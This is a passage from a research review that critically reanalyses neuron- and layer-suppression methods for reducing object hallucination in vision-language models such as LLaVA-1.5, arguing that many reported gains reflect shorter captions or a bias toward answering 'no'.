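Recall also need not fall in proportion to hallucinations. When Guo and colleagues varied the strength of suppression at layer 20, settings from 0.1 to 0.4 made both CHAIR-S and recall slightly worse than in the unmodified model. Going from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered CHAIR-S by 2.4 points and recall by 1.1 points. FADE's one chosen setting is therefore not enough to tell how much recall it would lose if it removed as many hallucinations as VISTA does.

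Caption length is a poor substitute for recall. PAI makes captions longer, yet they mention fewer of the real objects. Switching off layer 11 reduces caption length to 95.4 but raises recall to 83.2 percent and CHAIR-S to 58.0.

### Compared with simply stopping early

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) offers a useful comparison. Its method makes LLaVA-1.5-7B end its captions sooner by adding a constant to the score of the end-of-text token, without changing the model's internal units. A larger constant gives a shorter caption, so the model has fewer chances to name anything.

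| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 47.2 | 14.4 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| Stops earlier | 34.6 | 10.6 | 76.4 | 66.5 |
| Stops much earlier | 18.6 | 6.3 | 65.0 | 47.6 |

The first cut loses 0.33 points of recall per point of CHAIR-S, and the second loses 0.71. This makes FADE's 0.59 look worse, because FADE reduces CHAIR-S only slightly, and stopping early loses little recall in that range. PAI and VISTA are close to the two early-stopping results. The comparison across studies is rough, since the images differ and the unmodified model's CHAIR-S was 2.6 points higher in Guo and colleagues' study.

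Changing the prompt worked even better. When Lee asked the model to describe the image "briefly" instead of "in detail", CHAIR-I fell from 14.4 to 11.5 percent, and recall fell by only 1.5 points. FADE lowered CHAIR-I from 14.8 to 14.1 percent, and recall fell by 1.9 points. FADE barely shortens captions, so it must work differently from an early stop, but for this model there seems to be little reason to use it instead of asking for a brief description.

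A model can reduce hallucination by more than saying less would explain. RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on feedback from other AI models, has a CHAIR-I of 3.4 percent at a recall of 68.4. The original model, stopped early enough to have about the same recall, has a CHAIR-I of 7.7 percent. Saying less could therefore explain about 60 percent of RLAIF-V's improvement, but not the rest. Its captions are slightly longer than the original's (93 words against 90) but name an average of 2.2 types of object instead of 3.2, which is another reason not to measure detail by length. RLAIF-V's improvement came from training, however, not from suppressing units.

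### Where recall survives

FADE's best result is on InstructBLIP, where CHAIR-S falls from 63.4 to 49.2 percent, while recall slips from 73.7 to 72.9 and average length from 101.6 to 99.8. Recall drops 0.06 points for each point of reduction in CHAIR-S, about a tenth of the rate on LLaVA-1.5. If the result is right, suppression can remove many false objects while removing almost nothing else.

However, the InstructBLIP baseline in the FADE results is odd. With FADE, CHAIR-I falls from 38.5 to 14.0 percent. If the captions mentioned about as many real objects as before, roughly three-quarters of the false mentions must have disappeared, yet the number of captions with a false object fell by only 22 percent. Fazli and colleagues also tested unmodified InstructBLIP and found a CHAIR-S of 50.8, a CHAIR-I of 15.9 and a recall of 75.7. Hua and colleagues reported an even lower baseline. FADE may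 therefore have brought InstructBLIP roughly to the level other groups report without any intervention. Kim and colleagues found a similarly high baseline CHAIR-I of 37.3 percent, but their CHAIR-I figures are high for every model, including 29.0 for LLaVA-1.5.

The loss of recall also depends on the setting. For mPLUG-Owl2, Guo and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest CHAIR-S, which reduced CHAIR-S by 2.8 points and recall by 2.3. Another setting they tried reduced CHAIR-S by 2.4 points and recall by only 0.6. The chosen setting therefore lost 1.7 more points of recall to remove hallucinations from two more captions out of 500.

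Fazli and colleagues tested for the trade-off with six methods on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, CHAIR-S and recall had a correlation of 0.73 across the unmodified model and the six methods. Much of this comes from two contrastive methods that raised both scores, and without them the published figures give a correlation of 0.34. One attention-based method, CAAC, lowered CHAIR-S from 33.0 to 30.0 percent and left recall nearly unchanged (64.7 before, 64.8 after). On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR-S by 8.4 points but also lowered recall by 5.2 points, so it doesn't seem to preserve recall reliably across models.

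AFTER, which edits 64 attention heads, is another partial exception. On AMBER, it raised the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 48.7 to 51.4 percent and lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 31.3 to 30.3 percent. But AFTER uses AMBER data to choose its heads and to train part of the method. On CHAIR, it improved the hallucination score by 7 points but reduced recall by 3.1 points.

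A more selective intervention may do better. Wang and colleagues traced most of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations to unclear parts of the image. They mask only the few visual tokens behind a suspected false object and treat errors from scene priors separately. They report the lowest hallucination rates on AMBER among the methods they compared, with coverage slightly above the unmodified model's 51.0 percent, while most of the other methods lowered coverage. This supports the optimists for edits aimed at a particular object in a particular image, but FADE applies the same reduction to every word.

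### How a shift towards "no" raises accuracy

For yes-or-no questions, Kim and colleagues' absence detector shows the trade-off most clearly. It reads neurons instead of suppressing them, and changes the model's answer to "no" whenever it flags a word as absent. On adversarial POPE questions, it raises LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy from 79.8 to 84.8 percent. Accuracy rises from 68.8 to 91.5 percent on absent objects but falls from 90.7 to 78.2 percent on present ones.

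According to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), each POPE setting has 3,000 questions. Over 3,000 questions, the detector would prevent about 340 hallucinations but make the model miss about 190 more real objects.

A model can improve in this way without gaining any new information about the images. Suppose a model is asked about 100 present and 100 absent objects, and answers "yes" for 90 of the present ones and 30 of the absent ones. Its accuracy is 80 percent. If its 30 least confident "yes" answers concern 10 present and 20 absent objects, a stricter cut-off that turns all 30 into "no" leaves "yes" answers for 80 present and 10 absent objects, and accuracy rises to 85 percent.

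If a model already says "no" often enough, the same shift toward "no" lowers its overall accuracy. The detector lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random POPE questions from 89.7 to 88.1 percent, and Qwen2-VL's on adversarial questions from 86.8 to 85.5 percent. Across all six models and all three settings, accuracy rises for absent objects and falls by 7 to 19 points for present ones.

Lee tested unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the same benchmark and reported its accuracy $A$ and its share of "yes" answers $Y$. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of present and absent objects, the model correctly answers "yes" for a share $A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the present ones and "no" for a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + A - Y$ of the absent ones. The table gives accuracy on present objects, on absent objects and overall.

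| POPE setting | Unmodified (Kim) | With detector (Kim) | Unmodified (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.7 / 88.6 / 89.7 | 78.7 / 97.5 / 88.1 | 79.0 / 97.8 / 88.4 |
| Popular | 90.7 / 81.7 / 86.2 | 78.7 / 95.7 / 87.2 | 79.0 / 95.4 / 87.2 |
| Adversarial | 90.7 / 68.8 / 79.8 | 78.2 / 91.5 / 84.8 | 79.0 / 91.2 / 85.1 |

The last two columns are almost identical. With the detector, LLaVA-1.5 reaches the same balance between "yes" and "no" that it has without one in the other study. The most likely reason is the prompt, because Lee added the short-answer instruction from LLaVA's own test scripts. A difference in how the studies extract "yes" or "no" from the model's output could also contribute. The neurons may still carry information about absence, but the POPE scores are poor evidence that reading the neurons helps.

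Kim and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, about three-quarters of which have the answer "no". In an extreme case, on questions about text in the image, the detector reduced the share of true statements that InstructBLIP accepted from 19.0 to 3.6 percent. Overall accuracy still rose from 73.1 to 74.0 percent, but a model that always answered "no" would get about 75 percent.

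Whether suppression is worth the lost detail depends on how often the objects asked about are present. By the published rates, the detector helps LLaVA-1.5 only if fewer than about 64 percent of the objects are present for adversarial questions, or about 43 percent for random ones. Some of the loss comes from narrow training data. After the detector was trained on a wider range of questions, Qwen2-VL affirmed 81.3 percent of present objects instead of 76.5, which brought its adversarial accuracy back to 86.6 percent, just below that of the unmodified model.

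A shift towards "yes" can also look like progress. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports that visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy on random MSCOCO questions from 87.1 to 88.6 percent and the share of "yes" answers from 39.2 to 46.4 percent. By the same arithmetic, hallucination nearly quadrupled, with the model affirming about 8 percent of absent objects instead of about 2 percent. On adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" more than half the time, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

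Suppression can make a model say "yes" more or less often. FADE makes LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" slightly more often on POPE, while scaling down all 30 of LLaVA-1.6's hallucination components made it deny so many real objects that accuracy fell by 9 points. As a simple check, Lee adds a constant to the unmodified model's preference for "yes" until it says "yes" as often as the changed model. For four versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained to hallucinate less, this adjustment reproduced their POPE accuracy to within 0.8 points in every setting.

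### What the detector does to captions

Kim and colleagues also used the detector to ban flagged words while a model writes a caption. Their printed formulas swap the two CHAIR scores, defining CHAIR-S per object and CHAIR-I per caption. Under those formulas, 60 percent of the objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions would be false, but only 29 percent of the captions would contain a false object. The numbers make much more sense under the usual definitions, so the table uses those.

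| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.0 → 58.6 | 29.0 → 28.1 | 100.3 → 100.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 42.8 → 42.2 | 23.5 → 23.0 | 182.1 → 178.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 66.8 → 57.2 | 30.6 → 27.9 | 105.1 → 104.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 65.2 → 49.4 | 37.3 → 30.8 | 108.4 → 106.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.2 → 47.2 | 22.6 → 23.7 | 252.5 → 228.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.8 → 43.6 | 23.5 → 22.2 | 294.5 → 293.3 |

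Captions from mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP improve considerably while staying almost the same length. Kim and colleagues infer from the stable lengths that the captions stay informative, but they don't report recall. A model forced to drop "dog" could keep its caption the same length by adding another remark about the grass. Length is even weaker evidence for Gemma3, because its captions were capped at 300 tokens and most of them probably hit the limit.

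Qwen2-VL's captions did lose correct detail. Kim and colleagues explain that the number of false objects fell, and that CHAIR-I rose only because the shorter captions mentioned fewer objects in total. But a higher CHAIR-I means that false objects made up a larger share of those mentioned, so real objects must have fallen by a larger percentage than false ones. For example, if the detector removed 2 of 23 false mentions and 10 of 77 real ones, CHAIR-I would rise from 23 to about 24 percent.

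The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a similar problem. Its captions became 23 percent shorter, but the score GPT-4o gave them for the amount and severity of hallucination barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.8. The most favourable case is InstructBLIP with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions as it generates text. The detector cut its CHAIR-S from 57.4 to 36.6 percent even though the captions grew longer.

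### When the prior is right

Suppressing language priors could remove correct detail even if the suppression were perfectly targeted, because priors are often right. Huang points out that it can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous. For example, a blurred metal handle beside a plate probably belongs to a fork.

The point is easy to put in terms of odds. A reasoner who combines the image with prior knowledge adds the two on a logarithmic scale, and suppression multiplies the second term by a factor $\beta$ below one:

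$$\log \text{odds(fork)} = \log \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{fork})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{pen})} + \beta \log \frac{P(\text{fork})}{P(\text{pen})}.$$

Suppose objects beside plates are forks nine times as often as pens, and a pen is three times as likely as a fork to produce the blurred shape. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a fork. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are even, and with $\beta = 0$ they are 3 to 1 in favour of a pen. If the nine-to-one prior is accurate, "fork" is right 75 percent of the time, so removing the prior ($\beta = 0$) changes the answer to "pen", which is usually wrong.

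Suppression therefore helps on average only if the model overweights its priors. This may well be the case, since model outputs sometimes include objects with hardly any support in the image. But how much the model overweights its priors presumably varies between objects and scenes, whereas FADE uses one factor for all of them.

The usual benchmarks are badly suited to measuring this cost. Adversarial POPE contains many cases in which the prior misleads, whereas in ordinary photographs an expected object, such as a fork on a dinner table, is present far more often. Kim and colleagues deliberately left ambiguous cases out of the detector's training data, so its behaviour on them is hard to predict.

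As Huang notes, an object can also be present but not visible. If a car hides the lower half of a cyclist, mentioning a bicycle in the caption is a reasonable inference, but an annotator who marks only visible objects would count it as a hallucination. A yes-or-no test doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell", which may be the best one. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) is a rare attempt to preserve that option. It separates the effect of the image from the effect of the instruction, so that strengthening the image's effect doesn't stop a model from declining to answer.

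### Measures that belong together

Caption evaluations should report the number of different objects named alongside CHAIR, recall and length. In Lee's captions, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeated an object the caption had already named, so a model can lower its CHAIR-I by repeating real objects more often. Comparing the modified model with the original at equal recall would show whether suppression works better than ending captions earlier.

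For yes-or-no questions, *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for contrastive decoding, already reports accuracy on present and absent objects, as well as overall accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

Suppression can also damage abilities that neither kind of test measures. At layer 18 of LLaVA-1.5, raising FADE's strength from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the MME cognition score from 363 to 291. That score covers reasoning, calculation, translation and code. Fazli and colleagues tested fine-grained perception on the MMStar benchmark, and only 2 of 18 combinations of model and method improved by more than a point. Most of the individual differences could be noise because each category has only 250 questions, but more were losses than gains.

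Ratings by people or by another model could capture details that object lists miss, such as colours, actions and positions, but the available ratings rarely measure detail separately. Human raters scored captions slightly lower after Yang and colleagues cut text attention in 20 heads, but those raters judged overall quality. The GPT-4o score used by Kim and colleagues counts only errors, so an empty caption would score well.

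Guo and colleagues come closer with MMHal-Bench, on which GPT-4 judges both hallucination and informativeness. FADE raised LLaVA-1.5's overall score from 2.05 to 2.09 out of 4, which suggests no serious loss of detail. But the score for adversarial objects, the category closest to object hallucination, fell from 1.33 to 1.25. Since the benchmark merges accuracy and informativeness into one number, a gain in accuracy could also hide a loss in informativeness. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses a better design. It compares the unmodified model with a suppression method, using GPT-4o to score captions separately for accuracy and detailedness. Applying those two scores to captions before and after silencing selected neurons, with random neurons as a control, would test the optimistic view much more directly than CHAIR does.

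## Do the units carry over to other models, datasets and errors?

Papers tend to use "generalisation" for several different results. Suppose suppressing certain neurons in LLaVA-1.5 reduces hallucination. In another model, neurons with the same index numbers might have the same effect. If they don't, the relevant neurons might still lie at about the same depth. The search method might also work when rerun from scratch on the new model, even if it picks neurons in other places. Suppressing those neurons might then help as much as it did in LLaVA-1.5, but a search can run smoothly on a new model and still find neurons whose suppression doesn't reduce hallucination.

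### The same neuron in two models

It makes sense to speak of "the same feed-forward neuron" in two models only if both models started from the same weights. A feed-forward layer computes $\sum_i a_i m_i$, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so shuffling the neurons within a layer wouldn't change what the model does. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of a model trained separately from scratch. If both models started from the same weights, corresponding neurons usually keep the same number.

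Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, are such a pair. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* selected nine H-Neurons in Gemma with trivia questions and seven in MedGemma with biomedical ones. Three were on both lists, an overlap of 3/13, or 0.23. Within Gemma alone, the trivia and biomedical lists had an overlap of 0.29, so changing the model as well as the questions seems to have reduced the overlap only a little further. Both figures depend on three or four neurons, however. Changing the questions does matter, since *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found that H-Neuron classifiers lose most of their advantage over guessing when the subject changes.

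The clearest case of units carrying over between image models is the overlap between the number-copying attention heads of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, two models that use the same language model. Absence-aware neurons would be easy to compare in a similar way, because LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 both descend from Llama 2, and Kim and colleagues have already scored the neurons in both.

### The same depth

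Liu and colleagues compared where their two pathways lie in models with 28 to 48 layers by converting each layer number to a fraction of the model's depth. They describe a common layout, in which grounding components generally come later than hallucination components. They found no significant difference in layout between any two of the four models ($p$ between 0.23 and 1.00).

That is weak evidence of a common layout. Each model has only a few dozen components, and the test reduces their positions to a two-by-two table, so it would detect only large differences. Llama-3.2-Vision seems to reverse the usual order. Its three strongest grounding components lie 3, 8 and 31 percent of the way through the network, and its three strongest hallucination components lie at 18, 41 and 49 percent.

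Liu and colleagues also made a finer comparison, correlating the models' profiles of effect size by depth, and found almost no agreement. The six correlations ranged from −0.33 to +0.24. The strongest, between InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision, accounts for only $0.33^2 \approx 11$ percent of the variation. It is negative, so at depths where components of InternVL3-8B favour right answers, those of Llama-3.2-Vision tend to favour hallucinations. The 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 were no more alike than models from different families.

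Liu and colleagues infer that the broad layout develops as a model learns to use images, rather than from a particular architecture. There may be a simpler explanation: if later layers largely determine any answer, components that support right answers will tend to appear there in every model.

FADE depends on depth more directly. Guo and colleagues found their critical band, layers 16 to 22, in the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they shift it in proportion to a model's number of layers. Their results on the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B don't support this rule. Layer 18 of 32 corresponds to layer 22 or 23 of 40, but the best layer they tested was 34. They call layers 18 and 34 proportional, although $18/32 \approx 0.56$ and $34/40 = 0.85$. At the same strength, damping layer 22 raised the average F1 on POPE by 0.14 points, compared with 0.40 for layer 34.

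For InstructBLIP, Guo and colleagues chose layer 14, with an F1 of 82.7, over layer 17, with 82.6. The unmodified model scores 82.5, so these differences may be too small to identify a best layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B and mPLUG-Owl2 have the same best layer, 18, for most POPE questions, but that could be because both derive from the same earlier model.

The location of absence-aware neurons varies less between models. Kim and colleagues found the highest-scoring ones mainly in the middle layers of every model they examined, although "the middle layers" is an imprecise location.

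### Smaller gains on newer models

FADE reduces hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions but does little for three newer models:

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Average POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 → 46.6 | 14.8 → 14.1 | 86.0 → 86.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.2 → 31.0 | 7.4 → 7.7 | 90.9 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.6 → 36.6 | 9.5 → 9.5 | 87.7 → 87.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4 → 55.8 | 10.3 → 9.9 | 89.9 → 90.0 |

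The changes in CHAIR-S mean that, out of 500 captions, InternVL3 wrote nine more with a false object and Qwen3-VL wrote eight fewer. Four other methods also failed to lower CHAIR-S on InternVL3.

Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger models have well-optimised language priors, which leave less for any such method to correct. That could be true of InternVL3, which hallucinates much less than LLaVA-1.5. It seems less likely for Qwen3-VL, which puts a false object in more of its captions than LLaVA-1.5 does. Visual contrastive decoding also cut Qwen3-VL's CHAIR-S from 57.4 to 26.6 percent, so there were many hallucinations to remove. Without figures for recall or caption length, though, some of that drop could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

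Tuning is another likely reason. For LLaVA-1.5's captions, Guo and colleagues tried twelve layers and ten strengths and reported the best result, which probably overstates how well the method works. For the newer models, they moved the band by the proportional rule, which had already failed on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They tried four strengths on Qwen3-VL, and none changed its F1 by more than 0.2 points in any POPE setting. They present this as proof that the gains don't depend on careful tuning, but it could equally mean that the chosen layers have almost no influence on these answers.

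The moved band may also contain the wrong layers. Scaled to InternVL3-8B's 28 layers, it covers roughly layers 14 to 19. Liu and colleagues found that the three strongest grounding components in that model are feed-forward layers 19, 20 and 22. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the band covers layers 18 to 25, and the second-strongest grounding component is feed-forward layer 23. FADE may therefore be turning down layers that help these models answer correctly. Nobody has repeated the LLaVA-1.5 analysis that pointed to layers 16 to 22 on either model.

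The results are less clear for Contrastive Neuron Steering, which adjusts sparse features in the vision encoder. Lyu and colleagues lowered CHAIR-S by 3.9 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2.8 in the 13B version and only 1.0 in the newer LLaVA-NeXT. But CHAIR-I fell by 10, 9 and 12 percent of its original value in the same three models, so by that measure the benefit was no smaller in LLaVA-NeXT.

Across five models and three settings, the method raised accuracy on POPE by between 2.3 and 3.5 points in every case. If it worked by repairing faulty features, one would expect the gains to vary much more between models, because their encoders and faults differ. Gains this similar are easier to explain by a generic effect, such as making the most probable word more likely when the model samples its answers.

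### One autoencoder for several models

Lyu and colleagues note that models with the same vision encoder could share one sparse autoencoder. If the developers of two models left the encoder's weights unchanged, it produces the same vectors for the same picture in both, so the autoencoder finds the same sparse features. If one developer trained the encoder further, the stored directions $d_j$ might no longer fit its vectors.

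Their main experiments don't test reuse, since they trained the autoencoder on features from each model's own encoder. A more interesting question is whether a shared feature has the same effect on different language models. Setting one dog feature to −10 stopped LLaVA-1.5 from reporting a dog in the sheep picture. A researcher could make the same change in another model that uses the same encoder and check whether its answer also becomes "no".

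The autoencoder does carry over between image collections, since the features it learned from ImageNet still responded to recognisable things in MSCOCO photographs.

### New questions about familiar photographs

Most tests of object hallucination use the same pictures. POPE and CHAIR both rely mainly on MSCOCO, and POPE's three settings reuse the same images. The full POPE benchmark also includes A-OKVQA, which uses MSCOCO photographs, and GQA, whose images overlap with MSCOCO's. A method that succeeds on all of these has therefore been tested on new questions but on few new kinds of picture.

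Suppressing the hallucination pathway helps much less on AMBER, which uses separately collected images. Liu and colleagues kept the components and suppression strengths they had chosen on adversarial POPE questions. Suppression reduced hallucinations by an average of 55 percent on POPE, but by only about 16 percent on AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, which are nearly the same task. For InternVL3-14B, the reduction fell from 42 percent on POPE to almost zero on these AMBER questions.

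The absence detector shows a similar drop. Kim and colleagues choose new neurons and retrain the detector for every model, so only the procedure carries over between models. They keep the trained detector when they switch datasets. The table compares VA-QA, which supplied the training questions, with R-Bench, a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about relations between objects. R-Bench also comes from MSCOCO captions.

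| Model | Accuracy on VA-QA | Accuracy on R-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.6 → 83.5 | 67.6 → 70.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 80.2 → 85.2 | 73.8 → 72.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 74.7 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 74.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 76.9 → 87.5 | 71.0 → 74.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 80.0 → 87.1 | 75.3 → 76.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83.5 → 84.6 | 77.8 → 75.6 |

The average gain falls from 7.3 points to 1.2, and the two largest models get worse. For both, the detector is less accurate than the model's own answer on true statements and on false ones, so a shift towards "no" can't explain the drop.

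On SEED-Bench, a broader test that covers counting, reasoning and reading text, the gains look much larger. Kim and colleagues report improvements in all nine categories for three models and in seven for Qwen2-VL. But about three-quarters of the questions have the answer "no", which rewards a shift towards that answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions, gives both kinds equal weight. These are the average changes over the nine categories, calculated from the published scores:

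| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +8.7 | +1.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | +9.8 | −3.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | +7.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +1.5 | −0.9 |

Only LLaVA-1.5 became better, on average, at telling true statements from false ones. The other three mostly rejected more statements of both sorts.

Two smaller results come from photographs outside MSCOCO. Winoground pairs captions that use the same words in different orders, and Kim and colleagues turned some of them into what appear to be 104 questions, with equal numbers of each answer. With the detector, mPLUG-Owl2 answered eight more questions correctly, and InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL one more each. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, Lyu and colleagues' steering method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.9 percent. The benefits are slight, but neither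 result suggests that the methods do harm on unfamiliar pictures.

### From invented objects to wrong relations and attributes

A model can also describe real objects wrongly. It may make an attribute error, such as giving a dog the wrong colour, or a relational error, such as reporting that the dog is touching a ball when it isn't. Liu and colleagues had chosen the components of the hallucination pathway only for their link to invented objects, but they used AMBER to check whether suppressing the pathway would reduce these errors too.

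| Model | Existence errors | Relational errors | Attribute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −10% | −36% | almost no change |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −15% | −6% | slightly more |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −42% | −47% | −23% |
| InternVL3-8B | −15% | −39% | −17% |
| InternVL3-14B | almost no change | slightly more | −3% |

Relational errors fell by 36 to 47 percent in three of the five models. Attribute errors changed little in the other two models and in Qwen3-VL. Liu and colleagues propose that both relational errors and invented objects come mostly from language priors, such as an expectation of which things go together. Attribute errors may arise because the model extracts imprecise visual features, which suppressing a source of priors wouldn't fix.

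The results in the existence column don't fit this account well. The researchers picked the components by their effect on questions about existence, so existence errors should have fallen the most. But relational errors fell more in all three models with large relational gains.

A general shift towards "no" could produce the same pattern. The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test is "no", so a model that became more likely to answer "no" would improve on every question type. It would improve most on the types where "yes" often had only a small lead over "no". Suppose "yes" leads by less than one point in 40 of 100 relational errors but in only 5 of 100 attribute errors. An intervention that reduced every lead by one point would correct 40 percent of the relational errors and 5 percent of the attribute errors, even if the two kinds of error shared no pathway.

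This explanation is easy to check, because AMBER also has relation and attribute questions whose correct answer is "yes". If suppression made the model deny true relations about as often as it stopped affirming false ones, there would be little reason to think the two kinds of error share components. On POPE, the number of misses the same intervention added was at least as large as the number of hallucinations it removed.

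Whether absence-aware neurons carry information about attributes seems to depend on the model. Kim and colleagues added SEED-Bench attribute questions to the detector's training data and tested the retrained detector on other questions of the same type. For LLaVA-1.5, balanced accuracy rose from 66.9 percent without the detector to 70.7 percent with the original one and 73.7 percent with the retrained one. For mPLUG-Owl2, it fell from 73.9 percent without the detector to 70.7 percent with the original one and 68.3 percent with the retrained one.

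### What else suppression might disturb

A vision-language model inherits most of its weights from a language model, so a unit that affects hallucination may also affect tasks that don't involve images. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for units that are important for multi-step reasoning in both kinds of model. They gave word problems to a text model and geometry problems with diagrams to a vision-language model. They counted a unit as important if removing it changed the model's output by more than a set amount on every problem.

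Of the 6,312 units identified as important in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, or both, 4,703 (74.5 percent) were important in both. Cui and colleagues call these units neurons, but each is a single row or column of a weight matrix. Most of the shared units belong to the attention keys, which help determine where attention goes, and relatively few are in feed-forward layers.

Zeroing the shared units in three vision-language models reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, to zero. Removing the same number of random units from the same layers and matrices did much less damage. The models probably lost more than mathematical skill and stopped giving usable answers, because MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, on which even guesses are sometimes right.

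A small set of units can therefore be essential to nearly everything a model does. No one appears to have checked whether the units that hallucination studies suppress are among them. Some indirect evidence comes from suppressing a whole layer. Damping layer 18 of LLaVA-1.5 by half lowered the model's MME score for reasoning and similar skills by a fifth.

Milder changes to units that matter for reasoning look safer, as they can leave object hallucination largely unchanged. Cui and colleagues moved the weights of the shared units part of the way towards those of the mathematical model. In five vision-language models, this raised one of the MathVista scores by 0.2 to 4.5 points and changed POPE scores by between −1.1 and +0.8. To find out whether hallucination units can be suppressed without much effect on reasoning, researchers would need to run a reasoning test before and after suppressing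 them, with a random control.

### Models above 30 billion parameters

Few tests have used large models. Guo and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues tested up to 14 billion. Gao and colleagues found H-Neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, but that model handles only text.

The one exception among these image studies is a captioning test in which Kim and colleagues applied the absence detector to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The score GPT-4o gave the captions for the amount and severity of hallucination fell by 21 percent, from 78.8 to 62.0. But the captions also became 18 percent shorter, which could account for most of the improvement, since the score per token fell by only about 4 percent.

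Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to a model's internal activations. The strongest current systems don't give outsiders that access, so only the companies that run them could check whether those systems contain any of these units.
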